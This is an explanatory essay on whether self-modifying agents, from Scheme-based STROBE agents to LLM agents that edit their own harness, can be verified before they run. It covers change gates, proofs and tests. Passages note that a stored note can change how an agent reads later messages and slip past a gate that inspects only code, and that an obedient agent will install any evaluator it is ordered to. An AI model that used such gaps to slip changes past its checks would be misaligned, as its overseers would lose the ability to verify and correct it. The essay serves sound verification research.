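# Can a self-modifying agent's abilities be verified in advance if its interpreter changes during operation?

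## An agent that rewrites its own interpreter during a conversation

A self-modifying agent is a program that acts with some independence and can make lasting changes to the code that controls its behaviour, on its own initiative or at someone's request. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, among the ancestors of today's self-modifying agents.

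An engineer can learn what an ordinary program will do by studying its code before running it. This is less reliable for a self-modifying agent, which may change the code she studied. The problem is worst when the agent's interpreter changes, because the interpreter reads the agent's inputs and determines what they make it do. The same message can then have different effects before and after the change.

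Clement Jonquet and Stefano Cerri, computer scientists at Montpellier, built a system of this kind that is small enough to follow message by message. In the 1990s Cerri had proposed STROBE (from "stream", "object" and "environment"), a model of communicating agents. In *Cognitive Agents Learning by Communicating* (2003), Jonquet and Cerri extended it so that a conversation could change one agent's interpreter. They also imagined a society of such agents, in which nobody could prove that an agent achieves a task. One could only watch for emergent solutions, which appear when a problem arises and which nobody specified beforehand.

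### The agent as an interpreter

STROBE agents are interpreters for Scheme, a small dialect of the programming language Lisp. A Scheme interpreter computes the value of expressions such as `(+ 2 3)`. To evaluate `(+ x 3)`, it also needs an environment, a table that binds names such as `x` to values. *Learning Agents and Enhanced Presence for Generation of Services on the Grid* (Jonquet, Eisenstadt and Cerri, 2005) defines a language as this pair of an interpreter and an environment. Changing either one can change what the same string of symbols means.

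Scheme suits the purpose because its programs and data have the same written form, and because procedures are values, so a program can store a procedure under a name, pass it to another procedure or replace it. A STROBE agent interprets its messages with a procedure stored under a name in an environment that messages can modify, so a message can replace the interpreter.

Each message has four parts: a performative (a label for the kind of message), a sender, a receiver and the content, which is a Scheme expression. An agent sends an "assertion" to have the receiver define or change something, a "request" to get a value, and an "order" to have the receiver run a procedure. The receiver replies to an assertion with an acknowledgement, to a request with an answer, and to an order with a report that it has been carried out.

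An interactive interpreter runs a read-eval-print loop. Jonquet and Cerri add a fourth step, "listen", because an agent has to choose which message to deal with. The agent takes the next message from its queue, reads it, evaluates it, prints the result (that is, sends it back) and listens again. Before evaluating a message, it selects the interpreter and environment that belong to the sender. It keeps one such pair for every partner, alongside a global pair of its own, and copies the global pair when a new partner first writes. An agent with ten partners may therefore end up with ten different languages, all derived from the global one.

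### A new value, a new function, a changed interpreter

Jonquet and Cerri distinguish three levels at which a message can teach an agent something. At the data level, the agent gains or changes a value. For example, after `(define a 3)`, the name `a` stands for 3. At the control level, it gains a function built from operations it already has, as with `(define (square x) (* x x))`. Any programming language allows both kinds of change while a program is running. At the interpreter level, the evaluating procedure itself changes, which changes how the agent evaluates a whole class of expressions.

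Some abilities can be added only by changing the interpreter. Scheme evaluates all the arguments of an ordinary function before calling it, so an ordinary function cannot leave an argument unevaluated. A logical "and" that stops at the first false clause must do this, so it has to be built into the interpreter. *Dynamic Service Generation*, Jonquet's doctoral thesis (2006), works through a dialogue that shows this, although he did not implement this one. A teacher agent sends a student agent an "and" expression with two clauses, the first of which is false. Each clause adds one to a counter when it is evaluated. The student returns "false" and the counter stands at 2. The teacher then sends code for the version that stops early, has the student install it, and sends the same expression again. The student still returns "false", so the returned values alone do not reveal the change, but the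 counter rises only to 3 because the second clause never ran.

### The teacher and the student

The dialogue that Jonquet and Cerri did implement, in 2003, is about a performative that the student does not have.

The teacher first asserts the definition of `square`, and the student stores it and acknowledges. This is control-level learning, which leaves the student's interpreter unchanged. The teacher then sends a "broadcast" message containing an order to compute `(square 3)`. The receiver of a broadcast message is supposed to forward the content to everyone it is currently in conversation with. The student's message evaluator, the procedure `evaluate-kqmlmsg`, has no branch for that type, so the student replies with an error message that no such performative exists.

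The teacher now sends three messages. The first is an assertion containing code. When the student evaluates it, the code fetches the body of the student's own message evaluator, adds a branch for "broadcast", and stores the result under a new name. Because the student builds the new evaluator from its existing one, rather than receiving a finished one from the teacher, any earlier modifications survive. The student acknowledges the message but still cannot broadcast, since the new code is only stored in its environment.

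The second message, also an assertion, defines what Lisp programmers call a reifying procedure. It receives its arguments as unevaluated expressions, rather than as values like an ordinary procedure, along with their environment and the rest of the pending computation. This gives a message from outside the same access that the interpreter has. The student stores this definition too and acknowledges the message.

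The third message makes the change. In it, the teacher orders the student to run the reifying procedure on an instruction that assigns the new code to the name `evaluate-kqmlmsg`. The student does so and reports that it has. When the teacher then repeats exactly the same broadcast message that failed earlier, the student sends the order to compute `(square 3)` to all its current correspondents.

Jonquet's thesis has a plainer version that dispenses with reifying procedures, a method he calls consistent but "absolutely not scalable". The student first saves its old evaluator under another name, then stores a procedure for broadcasts, and then adopts a new evaluator that chooses between the two. If E is the old evaluator, B the procedure for broadcasts and m a message, the new evaluator E′ is

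E′(m) = B(m) if m is a broadcast, and E′(m) = E(m) otherwise.

Neither version has the student examine the code before adopting it. The student evaluates the content of any order and reports the result. The instruction that replaces the evaluator is `set!`, which also changes the value of any other variable, so only the variable's name shows that the assignment changes the interpreter.

The demonstration is also modest, and Jonquet calls it a toy example. Both agents are built the same way, the programmer has already given the teacher the knowledge it needs to teach "broadcast", and somebody has to start the conversation.

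### What stays fixed

Two things stay fixed while a STROBE agent's interpreter changes. The first is the underlying Scheme system. A program can overwrite Scheme's `eval` procedure, but Jonquet points out that this has no effect on how Scheme evaluates expressions, because the system relies on a primitive evaluator that programs cannot reach. To get an interpreter that messages can change, he and Cerri had to write a second one in Scheme and run it on top of the first (the design they borrowed allows a tower of them). An agent's message evaluator may become almost anything, but the primitive evaluator still executes it according to the rules of Scheme. Engineers call such a part the trusted base, because they assume it is correct and keep it fixed while the rest changes.

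The other is the agent's private global environment. In the 2003 paper, this environment does not change, and each conversation alters only its own copy. The student therefore applies what the teacher taught it only to messages from the teacher. If a third agent sends the student a broadcast, that agent still gets the old error.

This second kind of fixity is weaker than the first because it is a design rule that can be relaxed, as Jonquet did. In the thesis, the global environment "changes only for precise reasons". An agent might, for instance, adopt whatever 95 per cent of its partners have taught it. Several partners may also share one copy. The separation also depends on copying the environment correctly. A Scheme procedure keeps a link to the environment in which it was defined, so a careless copy would contain procedures still tied to the original. Jonquet reports that this problem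 was not easy to get round. Private copies also do not limit the effects of an agent's actions to one conversation. The student learned to broadcast in one conversation, and its first broadcast went to the partners in all the others.

### What verification would mean here

Checking whether the student can broadcast requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what an agent must do. The student's specification might be that when it receives a broadcast from the teacher, it must send the content exactly once to each current correspondent and to nobody else. Verifying an agent in advance means establishing that it meets its specification before it runs on the task. A certificate is evidence, which other people can check, that the agent meets its specification. It can be a proof or the result of a statistical test.

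Sometimes no complete specification exists beforehand. *Agents as Scheme Interpreters* (Jonquet and Cerri, 2008) describes a customer's agent buying a train ticket from Montpellier to Paris. It states its conditions one at a time, and the railway's agent adds each one to a search procedure that it is still building. When the railway's agent offers a ticket at €150, the customer sets a limit of €100. The railway's agent then offers one at €95 and, when asked for an alternative, one at €98. The search is thus specified as it is executed. One could still verify in advance that every offer will satisfy the conditions stated so far, but not that the agent will meet the customer's final conditions, because nobody has written them down yet.

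A test runs the agent on some inputs and examines the outputs, while a proof derives a statement about every input in some range from the program's text and the language's rules. Suppose the student answers 9 when asked for `(square 3)`. A procedure that squares its input would give that result, but so would one that adds six. Reading the definition shows what `square` does for all numbers, provided that `*` means multiplication and the interpreter applies procedures in the usual way. In a STROBE agent, either condition can fail, because an assertion can give `*` another meaning and an order can replace the evaluator. Either change invalidates the proof without altering the text of `square`.

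Testing can amount to proof when the possible inputs are few. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software that proposes improvements to itself and adopts them only if an acceptance procedure agrees. A machine checks five rules about that procedure on all 72 of its reachable inputs. One of the rules is that the software cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. The software's ability at its actual work was only measured, not proved. Its accuracy on questions kept out of the improvement process rose from 20 to 70 per cent.

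The two results concern different kinds of claim. A competence claim is that the agent succeeds at something, while a safety property is that it never takes a specified action, such as messaging anyone outside its list of correspondents. An agent that ignores all its messages has every safety property of this sort but no competence. One can also enforce a safety property from outside the agent by blocking the forbidden action, without understanding how the agent arrives at it, but blocking actions can't make an agent good at its task.

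When an agent changes, somebody or something has to decide whether the change goes in. The proposer is whatever generates the candidate, the changed version of the agent. The incumbent is the agent as it now is. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give these notions an exact form. Let p be the incumbent, q the candidate and J(p) the true score of p, meaning how well it really does. The gate is a procedure V that always halts, with V(p, q) = 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Then V is

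- sound if, for all p and q, V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), so that it never accepts a change that is not an improvement;
- complete if, for all p and q, J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1, so that it never rejects a change that is an improvement.

A gate is trivially sound if it rejects everything and trivially complete if it accepts everything. The student in the dialogue comes close to accepting everything, because the teacher is the proposer and the student installs whatever the teacher orders.

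Under these definitions, soundness depends only on how the candidate compares with the incumbent, so a sound gate may pass an agent that still fails its specification, as long as it fails less badly than its predecessor. The true score may be impossible to compute, since it can depend on everything the agent would ever do. A practical gate therefore uses a bounded score, which measures how well the agent does within a fixed limit on evaluation, such as a number of steps.

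### Three questions about one agent

"Can we verify this agent?" can mean at least three things once the agent can change. We write A for the agent, S for the specification, u for a change, and u(A) for the agent after that change.

1. What can the agent do now? (Does A meet S?)
2. What will it be able to do after one known change? (Does u(A) meet S, for a particular u that one can inspect?)
3. What will it be able to do after any change that a conversation might bring? (Does u(A) meet S for every u in U, where U contains all the changes, and sequences of changes, that messages could cause?)

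The student's current abilities are easy to check before its lesson. Its evaluator has no branch for "broadcast", so anyone who reads the code can see that the student does not meet a specification that requires broadcasting.

Verifying the agent after one known change is harder but still tractable. The equation for E′ shows that messages of the old types still go to the old evaluator, so anything already proved about them still holds unless the new procedure B changes something they also rely on, for example by redefining `square`. Verification therefore requires checking B and looking for such interference. If the teacher had supplied a completely new evaluator, none of the earlier results would have carried over automatically.

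Jonquet and Cerri stress that their method can alter every part of an interpreter. It could add new grammatical forms, or make the whole evaluator "lazy", so that it puts off each computation until something needs the result. If any change is allowed, U is about as large as the set of programs one can write in the language. It then includes a change that replaces the message evaluator with a procedure that returns "ok" to everything without doing anything. This example is enough to show that no competence of the student in that conversation survives every change in U, so the abilities of a student that obeys all orders can't be verified in advance. The question becomes interesting when something narrows U, when a gate stands between the proposal and the change, or when S is a safety property that the fixed part of the system enforces.

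### Language-model agents

Many current self-modifying agents are built around a large language model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic around the model, including the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the loop that feeds the model its input and acts on its output. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, often stay fixed while the harness changes. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for instance, a model reviews records of its own failures and proposes edits to its harness, while the weights and the evaluator that scores the results do not change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists several related systems: Gödel Agent modifies its own logic while running, the coding agents DGM and SICA rewrite their own code bases,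 and Live-SWE-agent starts with a single command-line tool and writes more tools during a task.

The parallel with STROBE is fairly direct. The fixed weights correspond to the underlying Scheme system, and the harness to the student's modifiable environment and evaluator. A stored fact is like a new value, and a new tool is like a new function. Rewriting the code that assembles the model's input, or that decides what to do with its output, is like changing the interpreter. Wei and colleagues draw their main distinction slightly differently, between changes to "interpreted state", such as instructions and stored experience, and changes to executable parts, so they group a new tool with a rewritten control loop. Adding to a log, or shortening the conversation history under fixed rules, does not count as revising the harness.

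*Harness-R1* (2026) notes that identical weights can give substantially different capabilities under different harnesses, so certifying the model alone does not certify the agent.

Pi, a coding agent by the programmer Mario Zechner, offers a close modern counterpart to the teacher's lesson. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Pi* that a user who wants a new ability asks the agent to extend itself. The agent writes the extension, reloads it without restarting, tests it, and repeats these steps until it works. Unlike the STROBE student, which received its code from the teacher and never tested it, Pi writes and tests its own code.

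The comparison is loose in several places, most importantly in the fixed part. Scheme has rules that determine what each expression does, so one can work out the effect of E′ on paper. Nobody has comparable rules for a set of weights, so one finds out what a new sentence in a prompt does by running the agent. The result can be surprising. In *Harness-R1*, adding a fixed rule known as Self-Refine to the harness lowered the agent's reward on all three benchmarks. Monperrus, in *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, compares coding agents with Lisp interpreters written in Lisp, and he also relies on tests where Scheme would allow derivation. He had a coding agent, itself generated from a 926-word specification, implement that specification again, and he treats the two versions as equivalent if they pass the same tests.

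A single change can also affect more than one of the three levels. In Scheme, `(define a 3)` stores a value without changing the evaluator. But if a language-model agent saves the note "treat messages from the finance department as instructions", it both stores a value and changes how it will read later messages. A gate that inspected only changes to code would let the note through.

A model and its harness are also less separate than Scheme and the programs it runs. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now use particular harnesses in the later training of frontier models, which makes the harness part of the agent's effective behaviour. Editing the harness can therefore put a model in conditions different from those it was trained in, even if the new code is correct by every ordinary standard.

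Changes also differ in how much they affect. The student's new evaluator applied to only one partner and did not change the global environment. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a harness revision must persist and load in later runs, so a bad one can disrupt tasks unrelated to the conversation that produced it.

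## The view that only observed solutions show what such an agent can do

Jonquet and Cerri imagined a possible future in which every entity on the Web would be an agent in one society that could grow without limit. Each agent would start with a speciality and just enough knowledge to interact, and would learn everything else in conversation, including how to learn and teach. Agents could even send each other interpreters before a conversation began, much as agents of the time exchanged ontologies (shared vocabularies). Jonquet and Cerri claimed that nobody could prove theoretically that an agent in this society achieves a particular task, and that "the only way would be to look at the emergent solutions which appear" when there is a problem to solve.

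Jonquet and Cerri called this scenario "still utopian". They stated the view in one sentence and offered no proof of it. In the French version, they wrote that proving what such an agent can do is "no longer" possible, which suggests that they blamed the way the agents evolve and thought one could still prove things about agents that don't change.

### The argument in steps

The sentences around the claim contain most of an argument for it:

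1. No two conversations are the same.
2. Conversations change interpreters, so no two interpreters evolve in the same way.
3. Agents pass on what they learn, in a society without limits, so nobody can foresee how the society will evolve.
4. To prove in advance that an agent achieves a task, one must foresee how the agent will have evolved.
5. So nobody can prove it, and one has to wait and observe.

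Jonquet and Cerri don't state step 4, but their conclusion doesn't follow without it. It is also the weakest step, because one can often prove something about every member of a set without knowing which member will turn up. For example, we know that the sum of two even numbers will be even without knowing which two someone will pick.

In the 2003 design, for example, an agent meets each new partner with a fresh copy of its global interpreter and environment, which never change. If someone has proved that the original interpreter answers a request for `(+ 2 3)` correctly, the agent will answer a newcomer's first such request correctly, whatever its other partners have taught it, provided that it copies its environment properly. The proof therefore covers every possible history. It fails in the utopian society only because agents there may also revise their global knowledge after studying what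 their partners have taught them.

Behaviour can also be unforeseeable to different degrees. Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, compares systems of many agents with chaotic systems, where one can't predict a trajectory exactly but can predict that it will stay near a shape called an attractor. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather well and the general character of each season roughly, but do badly at ranges in between. Fromm expects that an engineer may similarly learn which kinds of behaviour can appear in a system of agents without learning when or where. That would be enough for some specifications, such as one that rules out a kind of behaviour altogether.

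One can work out what the teacher's three messages will do before sending them, so the claim can't be about a single known conversation either. It must be about all the conversations an agent might have.

In that form, the claim is true of the student, which would install even a useless evaluator if ordered to. This obedience prevents proof, and the variety of the student's conversations has little to do with it. A different student could refuse to let messages alter its evaluator for the old message types, or anything that evaluator relies on. Its conversations could be just as varied, and its partners could still teach it new message types, but one could prove that it never loses the ones it started with.

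Jonquet and Cerri also describe a case in which one agent judges others by observation. The student has learned to broadcast, and the teacher has given it a fast procedure for computing Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it). The student wants help with a heavy computation that uses this procedure, so it asks all its correspondents to compute one Fibonacci number and chooses among them based on how long they take. It can do this because it has its own version of the procedure as a reference.

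This is a sensible way to choose helpers, and it requires no knowledge of how they work inside. But the student learns only how each correspondent performed on one small job, with the interpreter it had at the time. If another agent changes a correspondent's interpreter before the heavy computation starts, the timing may no longer be a good guide to its performance. The student also needs to know beforehand what counts as a good result, and in some conversations nobody knows that yet.

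### A specification that the dialogue writes

The train-ticket dialogue is such a case. The railway's agent uses a nondeterministic interpreter, in which an expression can have several possible values. The expression `(amb 1 2 3)` can take any of three values, `(require p)` rejects any choice that makes the condition p false, and `try-again` makes the interpreter search for the next acceptable result. The interpreter explores the choices as a tree and backs up to try another branch whenever a requirement fails.

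Jonquet and Cerri first show this interpreter solving a textbook puzzle about five people who live on different floors of a five-storey building. The programmer writes the complete specification into the program before running it, including conditions such as "Baker does not live on the top floor" and "Miller lives higher than Cooper". There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign floors to people, so one could check the answer (Baker 3, Cooper 2, Fletcher 4, Miller 5, Smith 1) against every alternative.

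In the ticket dialogue the customer's agent supplies the conditions in stages. Each time it adds some, the railway's agent rebuilds its search function, `find-ticket`:

| The customer asks for | Conditions in `find-ticket` | The railway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket from Montpellier to Paris | Departure, destination | "For when?" |
| A departure before 10:00 tomorrow, and an offer | Departure, destination, time | Train 34170 at 9:30, €150 |
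| Something under €100 | Departure, destination, time, price | Train 34730 at 8:41, €95 |
| Another offer | No change | Train 34392 at 9:15, €98 |

The customer takes the last offer, which costs €3 more than the one before, and never explains the choice. Perhaps the extra 34 minutes in the morning were worth the money. If so, the specification was still incomplete when the conversation ended, because it had no condition for that preference.

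Jonquet and Cerri present this as an advantage over the usual practice of specifying a program and then writing it. But it looks like a serious obstacle to verification in advance, because neither `find-ticket` nor a specification for it exists before the first message.

A good deal was provable at that point all the same. Let T be the finite set of tickets in the railway's timetable, C the set of conditions that the customer has stated so far, and T(C) the set of tickets that satisfy all of them. Using only the rules for `amb` and `require` and the way the agent adds conditions, one could prove before the conversation that, for every C:

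- every ticket that the agent offers belongs to T(C);
- a customer who keeps asking for alternatives will see every ticket in T(C), after which the agent reports that there are no more;
- adding a condition c never lets in a ticket that the earlier conditions excluded, so T(C ∪ {c}) ⊆ T(C).

These statements cover all possible customers, so nobody has to guess what any of them will want. They assume that each condition finishes running and changes nothing else. This assumption can fail, because a condition is Scheme code, and a customer could send one that runs forever or redefines `require`.

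Nobody could have proved in advance that the customer would get a suitable ticket. T(C) might have been empty once the price limit was added, or the customer might have turned down every ticket in it. So the example supports a narrower conclusion than the one about emergent solutions, namely that nobody can verify whether the agent will meet conditions that haven't been stated yet.

The railway's interpreter also stays the same, since only a function in its environment changes. Incomplete specifications are therefore a separate problem from changing interpreters, and one that a human ticket clerk would face too.

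### Edmonds and Bryson's case for experiment

Edmonds and Bryson (2004) made a fuller case for observation in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, which is about multi-agent systems in general. They began with two questions. The "programming problem" is whether there is a systematic way to turn any formal specification into a program that meets it. The "checking problem" is whether there is a systematic way to check that a given program meets a given specification. They proved that the answer to both is no for any specification language that can express basic arithmetic.

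Both proofs rest on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Edmonds and Bryson limit this problem by numbering all the programs and asking only about programs and inputs numbered up to a chosen n. There are finitely many such questions, each with a yes-or-no answer, so some table with n rows and n columns contains all the right answers. Finding this table may be extremely hard, but one can write a formal specification that only the correct table meets.

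Suppose a checker worked for every program and every specification. To find out whether program x halts on input y, someone could take m, the larger of x and y, and generate all 2^(m²) possible tables of that size. They would run the checker on each table until it found the one that meets the specification, then look up the entry for x and y. This would solve Turing's problem for any x and y, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. The proof for the programming problem takes fewer steps, since a program that turned specifications into programs would produce the right table directly.

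Edmonds and Bryson show that even a very simple agent system can run into this limit. In their GASP systems ("Giving Agent System with Plans"), agents only pass tokens. Each agent has a store of tokens and a fixed list of plans. At every time step, each store gains one token. The agent then carries out its current plan, which may include giving tokens to other agents and ends with a test of whether some agent's store is empty. The result determines which plan the agent uses next.

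GASP systems can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The proof uses an older result that a machine with only a few counters, and instructions to raise, lower and test them, can do the same. One agent represents each counter, and an extra agent collects unwanted tokens. A counter agent gains one token at each step. It keeps the token to raise its count by one, gives one token to the extra agent to leave its count unchanged, and gives away two to lower its count by one. By Rice's theorem, therefore, no procedure can correctly sort all GASP systems by what they compute.

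However, a GASP agent learns nothing and never changes its plans, so this limit does not come from self-modification. The result therefore fits poorly with the "no longer" in Jonquet and Cerri's French version, because if it ruled out proofs about self-modifying agents, it would also rule out proofs about fixed ones. Yet people do prove things about particular fixed programs. Edmonds and Bryson show only that no single method works for every program and every specification, which leaves open whether a particular agent can be verified.

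Edmonds and Bryson's other argument, which is less mathematical and in some ways more damaging, concerns the gap between a specification and what people actually need. When a bank installs a system to detect fraud, criminals change their methods in response, so using the system makes its specification out of date. A more abstract specification, such as "respond to changing demands", doesn't help much, because it is hard to show that any program meets it. A detailed specification is easier to check a program against, but harder to connect with the original goal. They call environments like the bank's "messy" and think that most real ones are.

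They recommend treating the intended behaviour of a system as a hypothesis, which is probably wrong if the system is complex. Anyone who publishes code for reuse should attach testable predictions about its behaviour. People who test the predictions would add their results, including the number of runs, the range of settings and the statistical significance. For an evolutionary search program, for instance, an entry might give the probability of finding the solution after t generations, for a problem of size n and a population of size m. An engineer could then see whether anyone had tested the code under the conditions she cared about, and avoid it or run new tests if nobody had.

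This proposal is much more careful than watching for emergent solutions, but it depends on the code staying the same between the tests and the reuse. Once the teacher has changed the student's message evaluator, the test results apply to a program that the student no longer runs in that conversation. Continuing to rely on them requires a proof or more tests to show that the change has not affected the tested behaviour.

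Fromm accepts the experimental method but thinks it is not enough alone, because there are too many possible systems and configurations to explore without some formal statement of the requirements to narrow the search. Edmonds and Bryson also accept formal work and ask for a better balance. They concede that designers who rely on design alone are something of a "straw man", because in practice everyone debugs.

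### Wegner's argument from interaction

Wegner (1997), a computer scientist at Brown University, had already made the more radical claim that no Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of "interaction machines", his term for systems that receive new input while they run. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, starts with its whole input on a tape and accepts no more while it computes. An airline reservation system is an interaction machine because it keeps receiving input from people it doesn't control. Wegner's reason was that the environment can always extend any finite description of such a system's input.

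Wegner then argued that no complete formal description of such a system is possible. If a logic is sound and complete, one can list all its true statements by listing its theorems. But the input to an interaction machine may be any infinite sequence of symbols, and no list can contain all of those. Wegner concluded that proving interactive systems correct is "not merely difficult but impossible". If he is right, no STROBE agent can be proved correct, even one that never changes its interpreter.

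One of Wegner's own examples, a program that repeatedly reads a message and sends it out unchanged, shows the problem with this view. No list could hold all the possible input sequences. Still, it is easy to prove that for every input sequence, and every n, the nth message out is the same as the nth message in, because each pass through the loop reads one message and sends that message. The proof covers all the sequences without listing them. It also establishes that the program never sends a message it hasn't received, even though Wegner held that one can often prove that correct behaviour exists but generally not that incorrect behaviour never occurs.

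He used the same program to make a better point, that one can't prove anything about what the STROBE student will be able to do without assuming something about its partners. The student can broadcast only if a partner supplies the code. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about chess can play two masters at once and win half the games by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. Each master faces a strong opponent, but studying the copyist would reveal no skill at chess, because all of it comes from the other master.

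Other computer scientists mostly attacked the claim about Turing machines. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, defended the standard view that Turing machines capture everything one can compute by a definite procedure. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, parodied Wegner by complaining that Turing machines can't toast bread. He replied that one can connect a Turing machine to a communication device just as one can connect it to a toaster, and that theorists had modelled interaction whenever they needed to since the field began. An unnamed teacher, in the University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, told students that Wegner had neither formally defined his interaction machines nor proved that they can do more than algorithms, and had ignored existing logics for systems that communicate. Goldin and Wegner (2008), in *The Interactive Nature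 of Computing*, still defended the attack on the standard view.

In *Are there new models of computation*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) give the reply that bears most directly on self-modifying agents. They imagine a computer that starts with a simple learning program and develops more sophisticated behaviour as somebody teaches it through a keyboard. A recorder stores every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, someone feeds the tape to a second computer that started out identical. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs as the first. So a machine that reads all its input from a tape can do whatever the interactive one did.

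The same would work for a STROBE student. An identical student given the same messages in the same order will end up with the same interpreter, because the starting code and the messages completely determine how it evolves. Engineers can therefore replay a conversation that went wrong and find the message that caused the trouble. But the tape exists only after the conversation is over, so Jonquet and Cerri could accept that the student's development is determined and still maintain that nobody can foresee it.

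Cockshott and Michaelson grant Wegner that a computer that takes input can gain any amount of information from outside. Their example is a computer with a blank disk and a start-up program of 2¹⁹ bits. If it receives no input, everything it ever writes contains at most about 2¹⁹ bits of information, in the sense that a program of that length is enough to reproduce it. In the broadcast lesson, the teacher supplies the information about how to broadcast, so someone who examined only the student beforehand would not find it.

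The Edinburgh teacher also observes that whether an agent counts as an interaction machine depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two interacting agents modelled together form an ordinary computation with nothing outside it, but if one models only the first and treats the second as its environment, the first becomes an interaction machine. One can therefore study the broadcast lesson as a closed system by modelling the teacher as well. This doesn't work for a society that grows without limit, because most of an agent's future partners don't exist yet. That case requires assumptions that hold for any partner, or limits on what any partner can do.

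Wegner recommended something close to this. He wanted engineers to replace complete specifications with a partial specification for each way of using a system. An airline reservation system, for example, would have separate specifications for travel agents, passengers and accountants. He accepted that engineers can still prove programs correct "under carefully qualified conditions", and that constraining a system's interactions enough turns it into an ordinary algorithm. He also wanted programs to check results while the system runs. These concessions allow for much more proof than his main conclusion does.

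### What proofs miss and what tests miss

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, asked how much formal verification can contribute to confidence in an agent system. He works in the field that Edmonds and Bryson criticised, and he shares several of their worries. He cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90 per cent of them, and software bugs no more than 3 per cent. Checking a program against its specification would have done little to prevent most of these deaths.

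Winikoff's main example is a robot that clears rubbish from a grid of locations. It senses how much rubbish there is where it stands, picks up as much as it can carry, takes it to a bin, drops it and carries on. To prove that it finishes the job, he defines a number that measures the remaining work. Let h be the amount of rubbish the robot is holding and N the largest amount at any location. For each location ℓ, let w(ℓ) be the amount that the robot believes is there, or N + 1 if it doesn't know. The measure is

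M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ),

where the sum runs over all locations. Picking up t units takes t from the sum and adds t/2 through h, so M falls by t/2. Dropping the load lowers M by h/2. Sensing an unknown location replaces N + 1 with N or less. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. M therefore keeps falling until it reaches 0, when the robot is holding nothing and believes that every location is clean.

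The proof assumes, without stating it, that the robot's beliefs are accurate and that bins exist. Winikoff found violations of these assumptions when he ran the program. If the robot believes there is rubbish where there is none, it picks up 0 units, so M doesn't fall and the robot repeats the action forever. If it believes that a dirty location is clean, it stops with the job unfinished. If there are no bins, it has nowhere to take its first load.

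Tests can also miss errors. Winikoff ran the robot from 35,840,000 starting positions, covering every combination within set limits on a two-by-two grid, which took just under 44 minutes. Leaving aside the case with no bins, the run found four kinds of error. A hundred random tests found only two of them, while a thousand found all four, including one that occurs only with an unlikely combination of rubbish, belief and carrying capacity. Without the systematic run, he could not have known that a hundred tests were too few. Such a run is not feasible for larger programs. He cites a calculation that an agent whose goals and plans branch uniformly to a depth of three can have more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible behaviours.

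He therefore recommends checking tests and proofs against each other in small steps. One first compares selected tests with a systematic search of a small range, then the program with an abstract model over the same range, and finally the results for that range with a proof about the whole model. If the results differ at one step, that is where to look for the mistake. For a self-modifying agent, an obvious assumption to look for is that the interpreter stays the same.

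Winikoff also gives a reason for wanting proofs that applies especially to agents that learn. When a task has two consecutive parts, testing them separately reveals little about the whole, because the first part may leave the agent in a situation that the tests of the second didn't cover. But if one proves that the first part always succeeds, and that its success guarantees everything the second relies on, this proof can be combined with a proof of the second part to cover the whole task. In the broadcast lesson, the first part is the change to the student's evaluator and the second is the broadcast. Someone who knows what the teacher will send can prove both parts and combine the proofs before the conversation starts. Otherwise, they can prove the second part only on the condition that the change leaves the evaluator in a suitable state, and must check that condition before the student installs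 the code.

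## The view that every change can be proved before it is made

Suppose the student did check each new evaluator before installing it. It would demand a proof that the new version meets some fixed requirement S, and refuse the code if any step of the proof failed. Its interpreter could then change without limit, and every version would still meet S, whatever its partners send and in whatever order. The proof is by induction: the first version meets S because its programmer has proved it, and each later version meets S because the student would not have adopted it otherwise.

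If this works, Jonquet and Cerri's conclusion doesn't follow, because one only needs to know the rule by which the agent accepts changes, not foresee how it will evolve. The student can also require the teacher to send a proof along with the code, so that it only has to check the proof rather than find one. Finding a proof can take years, but checking it only means going through its steps mechanically.

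In the broadcast lesson, S might be that the student answers every type of message it started with exactly as its original evaluator would have. The teacher would then have to prove that the new broadcast procedure doesn't interfere with the old evaluator, and the student would have to demand a proof for any assertion that gives `*` a new meaning. The guarantee covers only S, so the student's owner can't use it to determine whether the student will ever learn to broadcast.

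### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the most ambitious version of this idea. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements about their own provability.

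The machine has a solver, which works on whatever task it faces, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside. It runs for T time steps. Its state s is the whole content of its storage, including its own program, and Env is the state of its environment. Its utility at time t is the total reward it can expect from then on:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

The programmer first supplies axioms. Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes s. For example, the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps. Reward axioms specify what inputs and actions are worth. For instance, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Environment axioms contain the programmer's assumptions about the world, typically as a set M of probability distributions that might govern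 the inputs. The remaining axioms give the initial contents of storage, the utility function, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. The initial contents include the program that holds the axioms, which is not circular because a program can print its own text.

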